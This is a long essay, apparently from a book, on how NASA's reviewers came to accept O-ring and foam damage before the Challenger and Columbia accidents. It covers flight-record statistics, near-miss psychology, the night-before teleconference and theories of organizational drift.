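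The retrospective figure of 1 in 10 suggests that even the engineers were too optimistic, and that NASA was lucky to get through 24 flights. That estimate depends on a model and on knowing what later went wrong. Two losses in 135 flights is about 1 in 68, but that average includes many flights made after NASA redesigned the boosters.

The managers' figure didn't come from the flight record. In a 1985 safety analysis, which Feynman quotes, NASA argued that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noticed that NASA refused to estimate reliability from past rocket failures, the method Ullian had used, but cited its own past success in the same passage.

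### The same machine in the same conditions

The formula treats the 24 flights as repeats of one experiment, but NASA changed the putty, the booster case and the leak-check pressure during that period, so the early flights tested a somewhat different joint. An AI developer that replaces its model between trials has the same problem. Changes can make a system safer, in which case the old record is too pessimistic. But anyone who counts the old trials has to argue that the changes didn't make the system less safe.

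Past flights count as relevant trials only if they took place under similar conditions. No Shuttle had launched with its joints colder than 53°F, so there were no relevant trials for a launch near freezing. With no trials, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 100%, which means the flight record alone could not rule out any failure rate. Any confidence in such a launch had to come from laboratory tests or from an understanding of how cold affects rubber, and both gave grounds for worry.

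The calculation also assumes that launches are independent tests, and it is easy to miss when they aren't. If most of 24 launches take place in mild weather, they provide far fewer than 24 independent tests of the effects of weather. Failures of parts within the same machine can also be dependent. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in a history of risk analysis for the Shuttle, point out that one critical part with a low probability of failure can threaten a system less than several parallel parts that each fail often, especially if their failures are highly dependent. If two O-rings each failed once in 100 launches, independently, they would fail together once in 10,000. If cold stiffens both, the rate could be close to 1 in 100.

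### What a count of successes leaves out

Most flights would return safely whether the booster joint works as designed and hot gas never reaches the rubber rings, or gas gets through fairly often and the rings usually survive. Only in the second case would the rings be scorched, so someone who records each flight only as a success or a failure loses the evidence that would distinguish the two cases.

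Feynman wrote that if the Shuttle's risk were 1 in 100,000, as managers claimed, NASA would see only perfect flights and could not estimate the risk precisely. If the risk were much higher, a reasonable number of flights would produce troubles and near failures. The Shuttle's record contained plenty of both, so it was evidence against the managers' figure even though no crew had died.

Feynman used this kind of evidence to estimate the reliability of the main engines. In about 250,000 seconds of running, most of it on the ground, the engines had failed seriously about 16 times. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second, so the engineers were evidently fixing problems. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At 500 seconds a mission, that is one surprise in 500 missions for each engine. Engineers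 at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers again estimated 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman's estimate is rough, but he could explain how he got it. No Shuttle had been lost to engine failure, so a count of such losses would have given him no basis for an estimate.

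Anomalies also change which flights count as trials. A flight with undamaged rings doesn't test whether a joint survives damage. NASA recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights and found heat damage to the rings in a field joint on seven of them. (Other counts are a little higher, depending on what they include.) Those seven flights tested whether a damaged field joint holds, and with n = 7, the same formula gives an upper bound of 35%. An official could have accurately described the Shuttle's record as 24 safe flights or, much less reassuringly, as seven successful gambles on damaged field joints.

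### Temperature and the undamaged flights

NASA and Thiokol discarded useful information in a different way on the night before the launch, when they discussed whether cold made O-ring damage more likely. They compared joint temperatures only for the flights that had come back with damage. Damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, with no clear trend in between.

That comparison left out the flights without damage. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later printed two plots, one of the flights with "thermal distress" (erosion, gas leakage or excessive heating) and one of all the flights. Nearly all the undamaged flights were warm, so including them makes the link between cold and damage clear. Field joints were damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 19 launches at 66°F or above for which NASA had recovered the boosters.

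If temperature had made no difference, the seven damaged flights would have included all four of the coldest about once in 250 tries. This slightly overstates the case, because the cutoff between 63 and 66°F was chosen after seeing the data. All four cold launches also took place after NASA had raised the leak-check pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, which itself damaged rings. Six of the 15 flights at that pressure had damage, and the chance of those six including all four cold ones if temperature made no difference is about 1 in 90, which is weaker evidence but still hard to dismiss.

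Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley did the full analysis in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), using only data from before the accident. They used logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to the probability of an event, here damage to an O-ring, as a condition such as temperature changes. They found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. They estimated at least a 13% probability that a field joint would fail catastrophically at 31°F, which they took as the launch temperature. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced the estimate to about 2%.

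The 13% figure can exceed the 11.7% upper limit based on the count of safe flights because that limit applies to launches like the first 24, and this launch was not like them.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley had to extend their curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record, where its shape is largely an assumption, so nobody should rely heavily on the exact figure. They also knew to examine temperature because the accident had already drawn attention to it. Still, they needed no exotic method, and a hand-drawn plot of all 23 flights would have been enough to raise the question. In 1988 a National Academies committee auditing NASA's hazard analysis used the pre-*Challenger* O-rings as a worked example of trend analysis and probabilistic risk assessment, techniques that NASA could apply to other critical parts.

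### A limit that follows the worst harmless result

NASA often judged new damage against the worst damage it had already survived. A simple model shows how this reference point affects an organization's alarms, even when the hazard doesn't change.

Suppose inspectors measure the damage after each flight, and each measurement is a random draw from the same distribution. The organization raises an alarm whenever a measurement is worse than every earlier one. If no harm follows, that measurement becomes the new limit.

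The first result always sets a record. The second is worse than the first half the time. In general, the worst of the first t results is equally likely to be any one of them, so the probability that it is the latest is 1/t. The expected number of records in 24 flights is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/24 ≈ 3.8

One of those is the first flight, which sets a record by default. A limit fixed at the median of the distribution would trigger an alarm on half the flights, or about 12.

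The timing of the alarms is more troubling than their number. Over the last 12 flights, the organization should expect about 0.7 new records, compared with six alarms under the fixed limit. It has a 50% chance of seeing no new record in those flights, because the worst of the 24 results is as likely to fall in the first half as in the second. A manager who tracked only the alarms would see them become less frequent and might well conclude that the engineers were getting the problem under control, even though nothing in the model has improved.

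The limit also isn't based on how much damage would be fatal. It rises whenever damage reaches a new high without causing an accident, so the organization discovers the fatal level only when damage exceeds it.

This illustration is not fitted to NASA's data. The Shuttle's joints changed over time, and engineers saw several kinds of damage that no single scale can rank. Judged by depth alone, every later field-joint result was within the limit set by the second flight in 1981, so a rule of this kind would have raised no further alarms about those joints, even for the leak past the primary rings on STS 51-C.

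A limit fixed at the median isn't ideal either, because people soon learn to ignore an alarm that goes off every other flight. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, treats the choice of a warning threshold as an optimization problem and draws on her work on the Shuttle's heat-protection tiles. A low threshold wastes money and attention on false alarms, while a high one leaves less time to act on a real problem. Someone has to weigh these effects to choose a threshold, whereas the rising limit drifts because each surviving flight sets it automatically.

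### How people judge near misses

The arithmetic shows why an uneventful record is weak evidence. Psychologists and management researchers have studied why people still find it so persuasive, particularly when it includes near misses.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission ended in success, a near miss or failure. Students and NASA participants alike rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure. Only chance had averted failure in the near miss, so they were giving the manager credit for luck.

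Dillon and Tinsley ran further experiments to test whether near misses also change what people do. Students, paid according to their performance, drove a simulated Mars rover day by day, using information about possible wheel damage. They all received the same failure data, but some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those students were more likely to choose the riskier option.

Dillon and Tinsley found that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They had considered a Bayesian explanation, in which a sensible person might make the same choice because a rover that keeps surviving dangerous trips may be in less danger than the data suggest. An engineer who feels safer but has not lowered the estimate could report a frighteningly high probability of failure in a review and still vote to launch.

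Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found a similar effect with natural hazards. People who had read about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance, both among the general public and among people with a special interest in risk and disasters. The effect also appeared in evacuation decisions, and it persisted when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

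The effect can reverse, depending on how people interpret the near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with scenarios about household evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. Seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur made people take more risk, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encouraged them to protect themselves. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. Thiokol treated the heated secondary O-ring on STS 51-C as a resilient near miss. It could instead have seen a failed primary seal with only one thin ring behind it.

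Researchers outside this group have found much the same thing, which helps because psychology findings often fail when other teams repeat them. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, reports an experiment in which Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey gave 142 pilots stories about flights into doubtful weather. Each story began the same way but had one of three endings: the pilot landed without incident, flew into cloud and turned back, or flew into cloud and crashed. Participants judged the pilots who escaped from cloud much like those who met no trouble, but thought the pilots who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk. Most participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience, and Walmsley warned against generalizing to all pilots.

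Four studies in Kirshner (2021), *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, also found the effect, but its strength depended on how people were thinking. Participants prompted to think concretely, about the details of the case, rated the manager of a near miss more favourably than those prompted to think abstractly. Kirshner attributes this to base-rate neglect, meaning that people absorbed in a particular case give too little weight to how often such cases end badly. Dillon emphasises a weaker sense of danger more than a changed judgment of likelihood, and it isn't obvious that both explanations can be right about the same people. The difference matters for a review board because reminding members of the failure rate should help if Kirshner is right, but might do very little if Dillon is.

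A bigger limitation of these studies is that most participants were reacting to a story or a simulation, and real decisions don't always follow the pattern. In 1996, some people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then missed the state. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that this false alarm played only a minor role in people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. The experiments also tested individuals, whereas NASA's reviews were meetings. Dillon names group decisions as an open question, including which view prevails when some members have seen a near miss as a lucky escape and others as a sign of strength. The experiments therefore make it more plausible that NASA's engineers and managers took comfort from flights that should have worried them, but they can't establish how much this contributed to any launch decision.

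### When a clean record is good enough

Experience sometimes does justify a looser limit, and an organization that never learned from it would waste a great deal of money. Whether it does depends partly on how many trials the organization can safely run. Supporting a claim that a task fails less than once in 1,000 tries takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A warehouse can run that many in a week without endangering anyone if a box falls off a conveyor belt, but NASA had no prospect of testing the Shuttle that way.

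The trials also have to resemble what the new limit would permit, and somebody has to look closely enough to notice problems short of failure. For example, a road authority may want to let lorries cross bridges with cracks longer than 5 millimetres. If 3,000 lorries cross one bridge with a 7-millimetre crack, every lorry bends the same steel and the crack may be growing the whole time, so the crossings should not count as 3,000 separate trials. A better record would cover 300 bridges of the same design, each carrying normal traffic for a year with a 7-millimetre crack. Deciding beforehand how many bridges and how long a trial it needs would also help, because otherwise the authority can stop counting whenever the results look good.

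If none of the 300 bridges fails, the 95% upper bound on each bridge's annual chance of failure is about 1%, which still allows for three collapses a year across the 300. No road authority should relax its limit on that basis. It would have a good case for allowing cracks of 7 millimetres, but not 8, if inspectors also measured every crack, found that none had grown, and could explain from tests on the steel why cracks of that length do not grow.

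## Why the reviews before Challenger kept approving flights

Besides a count of safe flights, NASA's reviewers had years of test results, scorched O-rings and, on the night before the flight, a written recommendation from the manufacturer not to launch. People who have studied the case disagree about why the flight went ahead anyway.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident blamed flawed decision-making and poor communication. It thought the officials with the final say would very probably have delayed the launch if they had known all the facts, and it criticized Marshall's managers for trying to settle serious problems among themselves. This explanation implies that senior officials who did hear about such problems would have acted on them.

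A harsher explanation is that managers knew the joint was dangerous and flew anyway because they cared more about the schedule. Sociologists call people who make this kind of trade-off "amoral calculators". Journalists speculated that the White House wanted *Challenger* in orbit for the President's State of the Union address on the evening of the launch, but according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a review by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, nobody ever proved such pressure. If this explanation were right, we should find managers who privately thought the joint was unsafe, hid their concerns, and broke rules that stood in their way.

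Vaughan started from a version of this hypothesis but abandoned it, concluding that both managers and engineers had come to believe the joint was safe enough. If she was right, we would expect the engineers who knew the joint best to have shared that belief, and managers to have been willing to stop flights for hazards they recognized.

### Vaughan's three-part explanation

The first part of Vaughan's explanation concerns the work group, meaning the engineers and managers at Thiokol and Marshall who dealt with the joint. In October 1985, STS 61-A launched at 75°F and returned with signs that gas had leaked past the primary rings in two field joints. Mulloy correctly told the Level I review that this was "within previously accepted experience", since NASA had already accepted a worse leak on STS 51-C. Two months later, STS 61-A came up in the argument about launching *Challenger* as evidence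 that cold was not the cause of leaks. The warm-day leak made people less worried about a cold launch, when it might have suggested that the joint could fail in any weather.

Vaughan argues that the reviews could keep approving flights without anyone being careless, because each decision followed reasonably from the last and newcomers learned from their colleagues that flying with some damage was normal.

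The second part is what she calls the culture of production. NASA depended on Congress for its annual budget, and keeping to the schedule came to seem part of doing the job properly. NASA halted flights for faults that could plainly destroy the Shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it wouldn't delay them to study an ambiguous problem that the Shuttle seemed to withstand.

Thiokol's O-ring task force shows the effect of production pressure. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers that the joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. Only five of Thiokol's 2,500 engineers worked full-time on the task force. By 1 October its manager, Robert Ebeling, had written "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. The group requested tests of the rubber's springiness in September, but they still had not been done in January.

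Nobody had to oppose the work to slow it down. Preparing the next flight came first, and to get extra money Thiokol would have had to file a change request admitting that its design had failed. According to *The Challenger Accident*, the contract offered up to 14% of its value for saving money and delivering on time, and at most 1% for the company's safety record. (Losing a mission did carry a large penalty, but only afterwards.)

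The third part of Vaughan's explanation is what she calls structural secrecy, meaning that division of labour and reporting lines keep danger signals from decision-makers without anyone hiding them. Arnold Aldrich, the Level II program manager, missed the O-ring problem for several reasons. In the summer of 1985 Marshall discussed it directly with NASA headquarters, bypassing his office. Marshall then ordered new casings to test a better joint, but headquarters also funded those directly, so he never saw a request for the money. He should have received a report each time a ring eroded, but Marshall no longer classed erosion as an anomaly.

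Even reviewers who saw the O-ring data depended on the project's own engineers to interpret it, so Vaughan thinks the Flight Readiness Review ratified the work group's belief instead of testing it. But she overstates when she writes that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and its history. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, who ran the Level I review, knew about the launch constraint or Mulloy's six waivers.

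### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

NASA called off a launch attempt at 12:36 p.m. on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning, when a hard frost was forecast. At 2 p.m. the Mission Management Team discussed frozen drains and ice on the pad. Mulloy reported no constraints from the boosters. He testified to the Presidential Commission that he had considered the recovery batteries and the fuel modules for the steering system, both of which had temperature limits. Nobody mentioned the O-rings, which had no such limit.

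A Marshall manager had meanwhile asked Thiokol whether the cold was a concern, and Ebeling called his engineers together in Utah. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's booster director, was at the Kennedy Space Center and got the forecast, which was for an overnight low of 22°F and about 26°F at launch. He told Ebeling to involve Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, because he wanted the engineers, not the program's managers, to make this decision.

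On a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon to launch. Judson Lovingood, the deputy head of Marshall's Shuttle office, understood this as a recommendation to delay and proposed alerting Aldrich. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised some questions that needed looking into. Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, about the concerns but did not tell Aldrich.

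The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and connected 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol had faxed its charts, some handwritten, and the discussion started before the page of recommendations arrived. Boisjoly explained that a cold O-ring would take longer to seal, and compared it to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. He described the jet-black grease he had seen between the rings after STS 51-C, far worse than anything on the warm flight, 61-A. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how the rubber behaved.

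Lund then presented the engineers' conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Thiokol had never recommended against a launch before.

Marshall's managers objected at once. Mulloy argued that the data did not change NASA's case for flying, because the secondary ring would seal if the primary was slow. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning, but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. People with Mulloy in Florida remembered him asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy later told the Commission that he may have used some of those words. His point, he said, was that Thiokol wanted to invent a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

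Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, had so far backed his engineers. At about 10:30 p.m. he asked for five minutes to confer privately, and Thiokol went off the line for half an hour.

In Utah the company's senior executive, Jerald Mason, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked up to the executives and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both men stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four executives present decided among themselves. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

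During the break, McDonald argued with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida. Reinartz had objected to the 53°F limit because the motor was supposed to work between 40 and 90°F, but a launch at 26°F would be well below that range too. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine". He said the specification could not have been referring to the propellant's average temperature, because so much propellant would barely cool after several hours at 100 below zero.

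When Thiokol came back on the line at eleven, Kilminster said the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. He argued that a primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary didn't. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Marshall's managers did not know that Thiokol's executives had overruled their engineers.

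After the call, McDonald again argued against launching, citing the O-rings, the ice and the rough seas that had forced the booster recovery ships to head back towards shore. He said he would not want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry. Mulloy and Reinartz then phoned Aldrich about the ice and the ships, which might not reach the boosters in time to save their parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. In the morning an inspection crew measured 8°F near the bottom of the right booster and did not report it, because NASA had no limit for surface temperature.

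### How the burden of proof moved

Boisjoly told the Commission that Thiokol's engineers had been asked, in effect, to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Normally a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. Lund gave the same explanation for changing his mind. He said the executives had started looking that evening for proof that the motor would fail, and "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

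No evidence could have met the standard of proving that the cold would make all six field joints fail. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that five of them held on *Challenger*'s last flight.

The burden of proof mattered so much because the evidence was thin. Even if the engineers had also plotted the flights without O-ring damage, they would still have been extrapolating to a colder launch than any before it. Given the same charts, a review that required someone to show the launch was safe would have delayed it, while one that required someone to show it was unsafe would have approved it.

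Marshall's managers denied reversing the burden. They said they had asked the usual hard questions, and needed solid data before overturning a case for flying that NASA had relied on since the second Shuttle flight. Frank Adams, Mulloy's deputy, said he had sat through thousands of discussions like it. Others at Marshall found it strange. William Riehl, a materials engineer, wrote in his notes during the call, "did you ever expect to see MSFC want to fly when MTI-Wasatch didn't?" (MSFC was Marshall and MTI-Wasatch was Thiokol's Utah division.)

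The managers' defence probably explains how the burden of proof shifted without anyone deciding to shift it. By 1986, flying with a joint that sometimes leaked was accepted practice, so a temperature limit looked like a change that needed justifying, even though the original design requirements would have required a justification for the leaks.

### Fine-tuning, migration and drift

Vaughan mostly explains how people came to reinterpret damage they had seen, while other writers have tried to explain why organizations keep moving towards danger.

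In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) describe a process they call fine-tuning. Engineers and managers have partly inconsistent goals, and both adjust the system as they learn from experience. Each success makes them more confident, while the adjustments reduce the real chance of success, and this continues until something serious breaks. This adds to Vaughan's account the possibility that an organization makes its technology more dangerous by trying to improve it. For example, NASA's high-pressure leak check damaged the putty. But fine-tuning doesn't always make things worse. By Feynman's count, serious failures of the main engines became much rarer as engineers worked on the engines.

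*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains why the movement has a direction. Rasmussen models work as a space with three boundaries: business failure, an unmanageable workload, and the edge of safe operation. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push people away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and people move away from the second by finding easier ways to work. In the model, these two pressures make the variations drift steadily towards the edge of safe operation.

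Backups make it hard to see where safe operation ends. If one of several defences fails, nothing happens, and how close one person's actions come to causing an accident depends on what others have done to the remaining defences. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate departments had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking. Each decision saved time or money in the department's own area, but no department could easily see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen argues that if the final mistake had not set off such an accident, something else would have later.

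That helps explain why it is not very informative to say that cold weather caused the loss of *Challenger*. But workers could see the damage to the Shuttle's O-rings whenever they took the boosters apart, so invisible defences cannot be the full explanation. We still need an account like Vaughan's of why visible damage stopped worrying people.

Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, applies similar ideas to Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after the screw mechanism that moved the horizontal part of its tail failed. The mechanism needed regular greasing to stop its threads from wearing away. In the 1960s the manufacturer recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval had grown to 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 it became eight months, with no limit on flight hours, which for Alaska meant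 about 2,550 hours. The interval between checks for wear also grew, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550.

Dekker calls this drift into failure, and he adds to Vaughan's account that an organization can drift even without an anomaly to reinterpret. Airline mechanics, for example, did not have to record the wear they measured, so nobody could follow the trend. He also adds that an organization gets much better feedback about savings than about safety. An airline knows at once how many hours of maintenance it has saved, but it can't measure how much safety it gave up, and every safe landing makes the longer maintenance interval look justified.

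Dekker stresses that nobody broke a rule by extending the intervals, and that the regulator agreed to the longer gaps between wear checks. But details in his own account suggest that more ordinary failings may also have played a part. The recovered screw showed no sign of proper greasing at its last service, and the airline measured wear with a homemade tool that fell far short of the manufacturer's specification.

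### Choice, power and blame

Boisjoly and McDonald, who took part in these events, put more weight on individual people's choices. Boisjoly accepted that managers may overrule an engineer, but he called the launch "clearly a management decision" and thought it was the wrong one. According to Aerossurance, McDonald accuses some people at NASA and Thiokol of being untruthful after the accident in his later book, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*. The Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its recommendation "to accommodate a major customer".

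Thiokol had a motive to approve flights. Its contract was up for renewal, and in December 1985 NASA had announced rules for choosing a second supplier of booster motors. There is also some evidence that Marshall withheld information. Before the August 1985 briefing at headquarters, it apparently told Thiokol to delete from the conclusions a sentence saying that low temperatures made the sealing problem worse. Reinartz admitted that he had decided not to tell Aldrich about the teleconference. Cecil Houston, Marshall's representative at Kennedy, said that "we had always done it before" and attributed the silence to rivalry between NASA centres.

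At least at Marshall, the rest of the evidence does not fit well with the idea that managers were amoral calculators. NASA had postponed the launch for wind that same day. A manager who privately feared a disaster had a good excuse to wait, because the contractor had recommended it in writing and had at first suggested a delay of only a few hours. Hardy even said he would accept that recommendation. Mulloy worried about a lasting 53°F limit, which could have delayed flights for months, but that gave him no reason to launch a Shuttle he expected to lose. He told the Commission he thought the risk was essentially the same as on earlier flights. Commission members also misunderstood some of the supposed rule-breaking, taking NASA's formal waivers to mean that managers were ignoring requirements.

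Poor communication explains less than the Commission thought. Headquarters was briefed on the history of O-ring erosion in August 1985 and let flights continue. Lucas learned at five o'clock on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had initially opposed it, but he did nothing because he had also seen the company's signed recommendation to launch. He later said he would have objected if he had known that almost all the engineers were against it, though hindsight makes that claim less reliable.

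The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that power explains more than culture. He argued that managers overruled engineers because they could, and that talk of culture obscures this. But Vaughan herself criticizes the Commission for leaving out managers' power over engineers, and she traces much of the production pressure to budget decisions by Congress and the White House.

I think Vaughan and Perrow are right about different periods. For years no manager had to force engineers to accept the joint. Boisjoly's main chart on the night of the teleconference came word for word from the August briefing, where it had set out the reasons for continuing to fly. He told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions because the rings stayed in contact with the metal for the first fraction of a second. Because he fought hardest against the launch, his chart and testimony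 are strong evidence of a shared belief that the joint was acceptable.

On the last night, though, the engineers no longer shared the belief, and rank decided the outcome. This was true at Marshall as well as in Utah. Ben Powers, a motor engineer at Marshall, told his boss that it was too cold to launch and that he supported Thiokol "100 percent". His boss did not pass this on, and Powers kept quiet on the call because, he said, "you don't override your chain of command." Hardy consulted his senior advisers but not all his engineers, so he never heard the objection.

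Critics also charge that Vaughan excuses individuals by explaining so much through culture and structure. She replies that blaming individuals doesn't prevent the next accident. After *Challenger*, the managers responsible moved to other jobs or retired early, and other people at NASA later accepted foam damage in much the same way. When she presented her ideas at NASA headquarters, two administrators asked why the agency couldn't solve the problem by replacing individuals, meaning the engineers who had tried to prevent the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents and then backed down.

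Replacing the managers was not enough to prevent a recurrence, but their choices may still have made a difference. Reinartz didn't tell Aldrich about Thiokol's objections when they spoke that night, though nothing in NASA's structure prevented him from doing so.

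## Why it happened again with Columbia

After *Challenger*, NASA spent 32 months redesigning and testing the booster joint, and the Shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew. Over the same years, its managers came to accept a different kind of damage, caused by insulating foam that kept breaking off the External Tank and hitting the orbiter.

### Foam that should have stayed on the tank

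The tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F and liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Without insulation, thick ice would have formed on its surface and could have hit the orbiter during launch, so the foam was partly there to prevent debris. Machines sprayed an inch or two of foam over most of the tank. Workers shaped some thicker pieces by hand, including the two bipod ramps, which covered the fittings where struts held the front of the orbiter.

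According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the original requirements allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, except material that normal heating wore away. Designers therefore assumed that only tiny pieces would reach the orbiter. They required its heat protection to withstand impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a penny dropped one foot. The estimated size, density and speed of the foam that hit *Columbia* in 2003 imply an energy of more than 12,000 foot-pounds, about two million times as much.

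Debris damaged the orbiter on every flight, leaving an average of 143 dents in the tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. The Board had pictures of the tank from 79 of the 113 missions, and 65 of those missions showed missing foam. For the missions without pictures, it inferred foam loss from the dents. The left bipod ramp, the part that destroyed *Columbia*, had lost foam on seven of the 72 missions with pictures good enough to check, or about 10%. NASA did not discover two of those losses, from 1992 and 1994, until the Board asked it to review its old film. Nobody ever saw the right ramp lose foam, and NASA could not explain why.

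Senior managers knew about the foam at the time of *Challenger*. Arnold Aldrich, the program manager, described it to the Presidential Commission to illustrate how well the Shuttle program managed risk. Pieces up to a foot long had come off several tanks and damaged an orbiter. Aldrich said NASA wanted to keep launching if it could, so engineers had discussed how much damage would be acceptable.

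### What each label allowed

A problem's official label, such as "In-Flight Anomaly" or "in-family", determined who had to work on it and whether the next Shuttle could fly in the meantime.

| Label | Meaning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| In-Flight Anomaly | A problem that NASA had formally flagged after a flight | A named organization had to resolve it, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch |
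| Action | An assignment to investigate, with a due date | The Shuttle could fly before the answer arrived, and the next readiness review did not have to discuss it |
| Out-of-family | Outside the expected range, or new | NASA and contractor engineers had to examine it together |
| In-family | Seen before, analysed and understood | It got less attention, and managers could cite the label when closing an anomaly |
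| Accepted risk | A known threat that NASA could not eliminate and thought unlikely to recur | Flights continued, with the danger on record |
| No safety-of-flight issue | A known condition that did not threaten the crew or vehicle | Flights continued, and any damage became a repair job |

Foam loss fitted some of these definitions badly. Accepted risks were supposed to be unlikely to recur, but foam came off on most flights. Foam loss was not properly in-family either, because engineers did not understand why it happened.

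The left bipod ramp is first known to have lost foam on STS-7 in June 1983, when a 19-by-12-inch piece broke away. NASA declared an In-Flight Anomaly, as its rules required. At the next readiness review, managers closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the tiles. The paperwork did not mention any correction to the foam. NASA had treated the damage to the tiles, which are easy to replace, as the problem to solve.

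The most alarming strike before *Columbia* involved a different material, insulation from the nose of a booster, which hit *Atlantis* during STS-27R in December 1988 and left 707 dents. Mission Control had the crew inspect the orbiter with a camera on its robot arm, and the commander, Robert Gibson, later said that it "looked like it had been blasted by a shotgun". One tile was missing. By chance, it had covered a thick aluminium plate, and Gibson thought the heat of re-entry might have burned through without that plate. NASA changed the booster material and closed the anomaly before the next flight. Investigators recommended better records of tile damage and a search for ways to eliminate debris, but the records did not improve.

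By 1990, NASA was describing foam damage in readiness reviews as a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it affected how long workers needed to prepare the orbiter for its next mission. In early 1992 NASA for the first time launched a mission, STS-45, with the previous flight's foam anomaly still open. That June, foam from the bipod ramp on STS-50 gouged a tile 9 inches long and half an inch deep, the largest area of tile damage up to then. The office responsible for how the Shuttle's parts affected one another closed its anomaly as an "accepted flight risk", while the external tank's managers closed theirs as not a safety issue. In 1993 NASA closed two more foam anomalies as in-family.

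NASA could still respond to an unusual result. After STS-87 in 1997, inspectors counted 109 dents longer than an inch and classified the damage as out-of-family. Engineers traced the extra foam loss to a new gas used in making the foam, then thinned and vented the foam over nine missions. They closed the anomaly once the loss had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Board pointed out that this was the level NASA had been used to before. NASA was now judging damage against the usual amount, although the written requirement still allowed no debris.

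### STS-112 and the deadline that slipped

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after *Atlantis* lifted off on STS-112, a piece about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off the left bipod ramp. It hit the ring that attached a booster to the tank and tore a hole 3 inches deep in the ring's insulation.

The engineers who reviewed launch photographs recommended classifying the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier bipod foam loss it knew about. The Program Requirements Control Board, a committee of senior managers chaired by the Shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, instead gave the tank project an action to find the cause and propose a correction by 5 December. The next mission, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November, before NASA expected an answer. The deadline later slipped until after STS-107, *Columbia*'s mission. If the ramp lost foam on one flight in ten, flying two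 missions before getting an answer meant accepting about a 19% chance of at least one more foam loss.

At the readiness review for STS-113 on 31 October, Jerry Smelser, the tank project manager, argued for flying. In his slides, he said that foam had never caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights, that the ramp's design and manufacture had not changed, and that the workers who made it each had more than 20 years' experience. He put the chance of foam loss at "no higher/no lower than previous flights" and concluded that there was "no added risk".

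The design had in fact changed since the earlier losses. Even the accurate statements gave little reason to expect the next ramp to stay on, since experienced workers had also made the one that just failed. An unchanged probability meant only that the hazard was as large as before. Nobody had calculated what a piece of that size would do to a wing.

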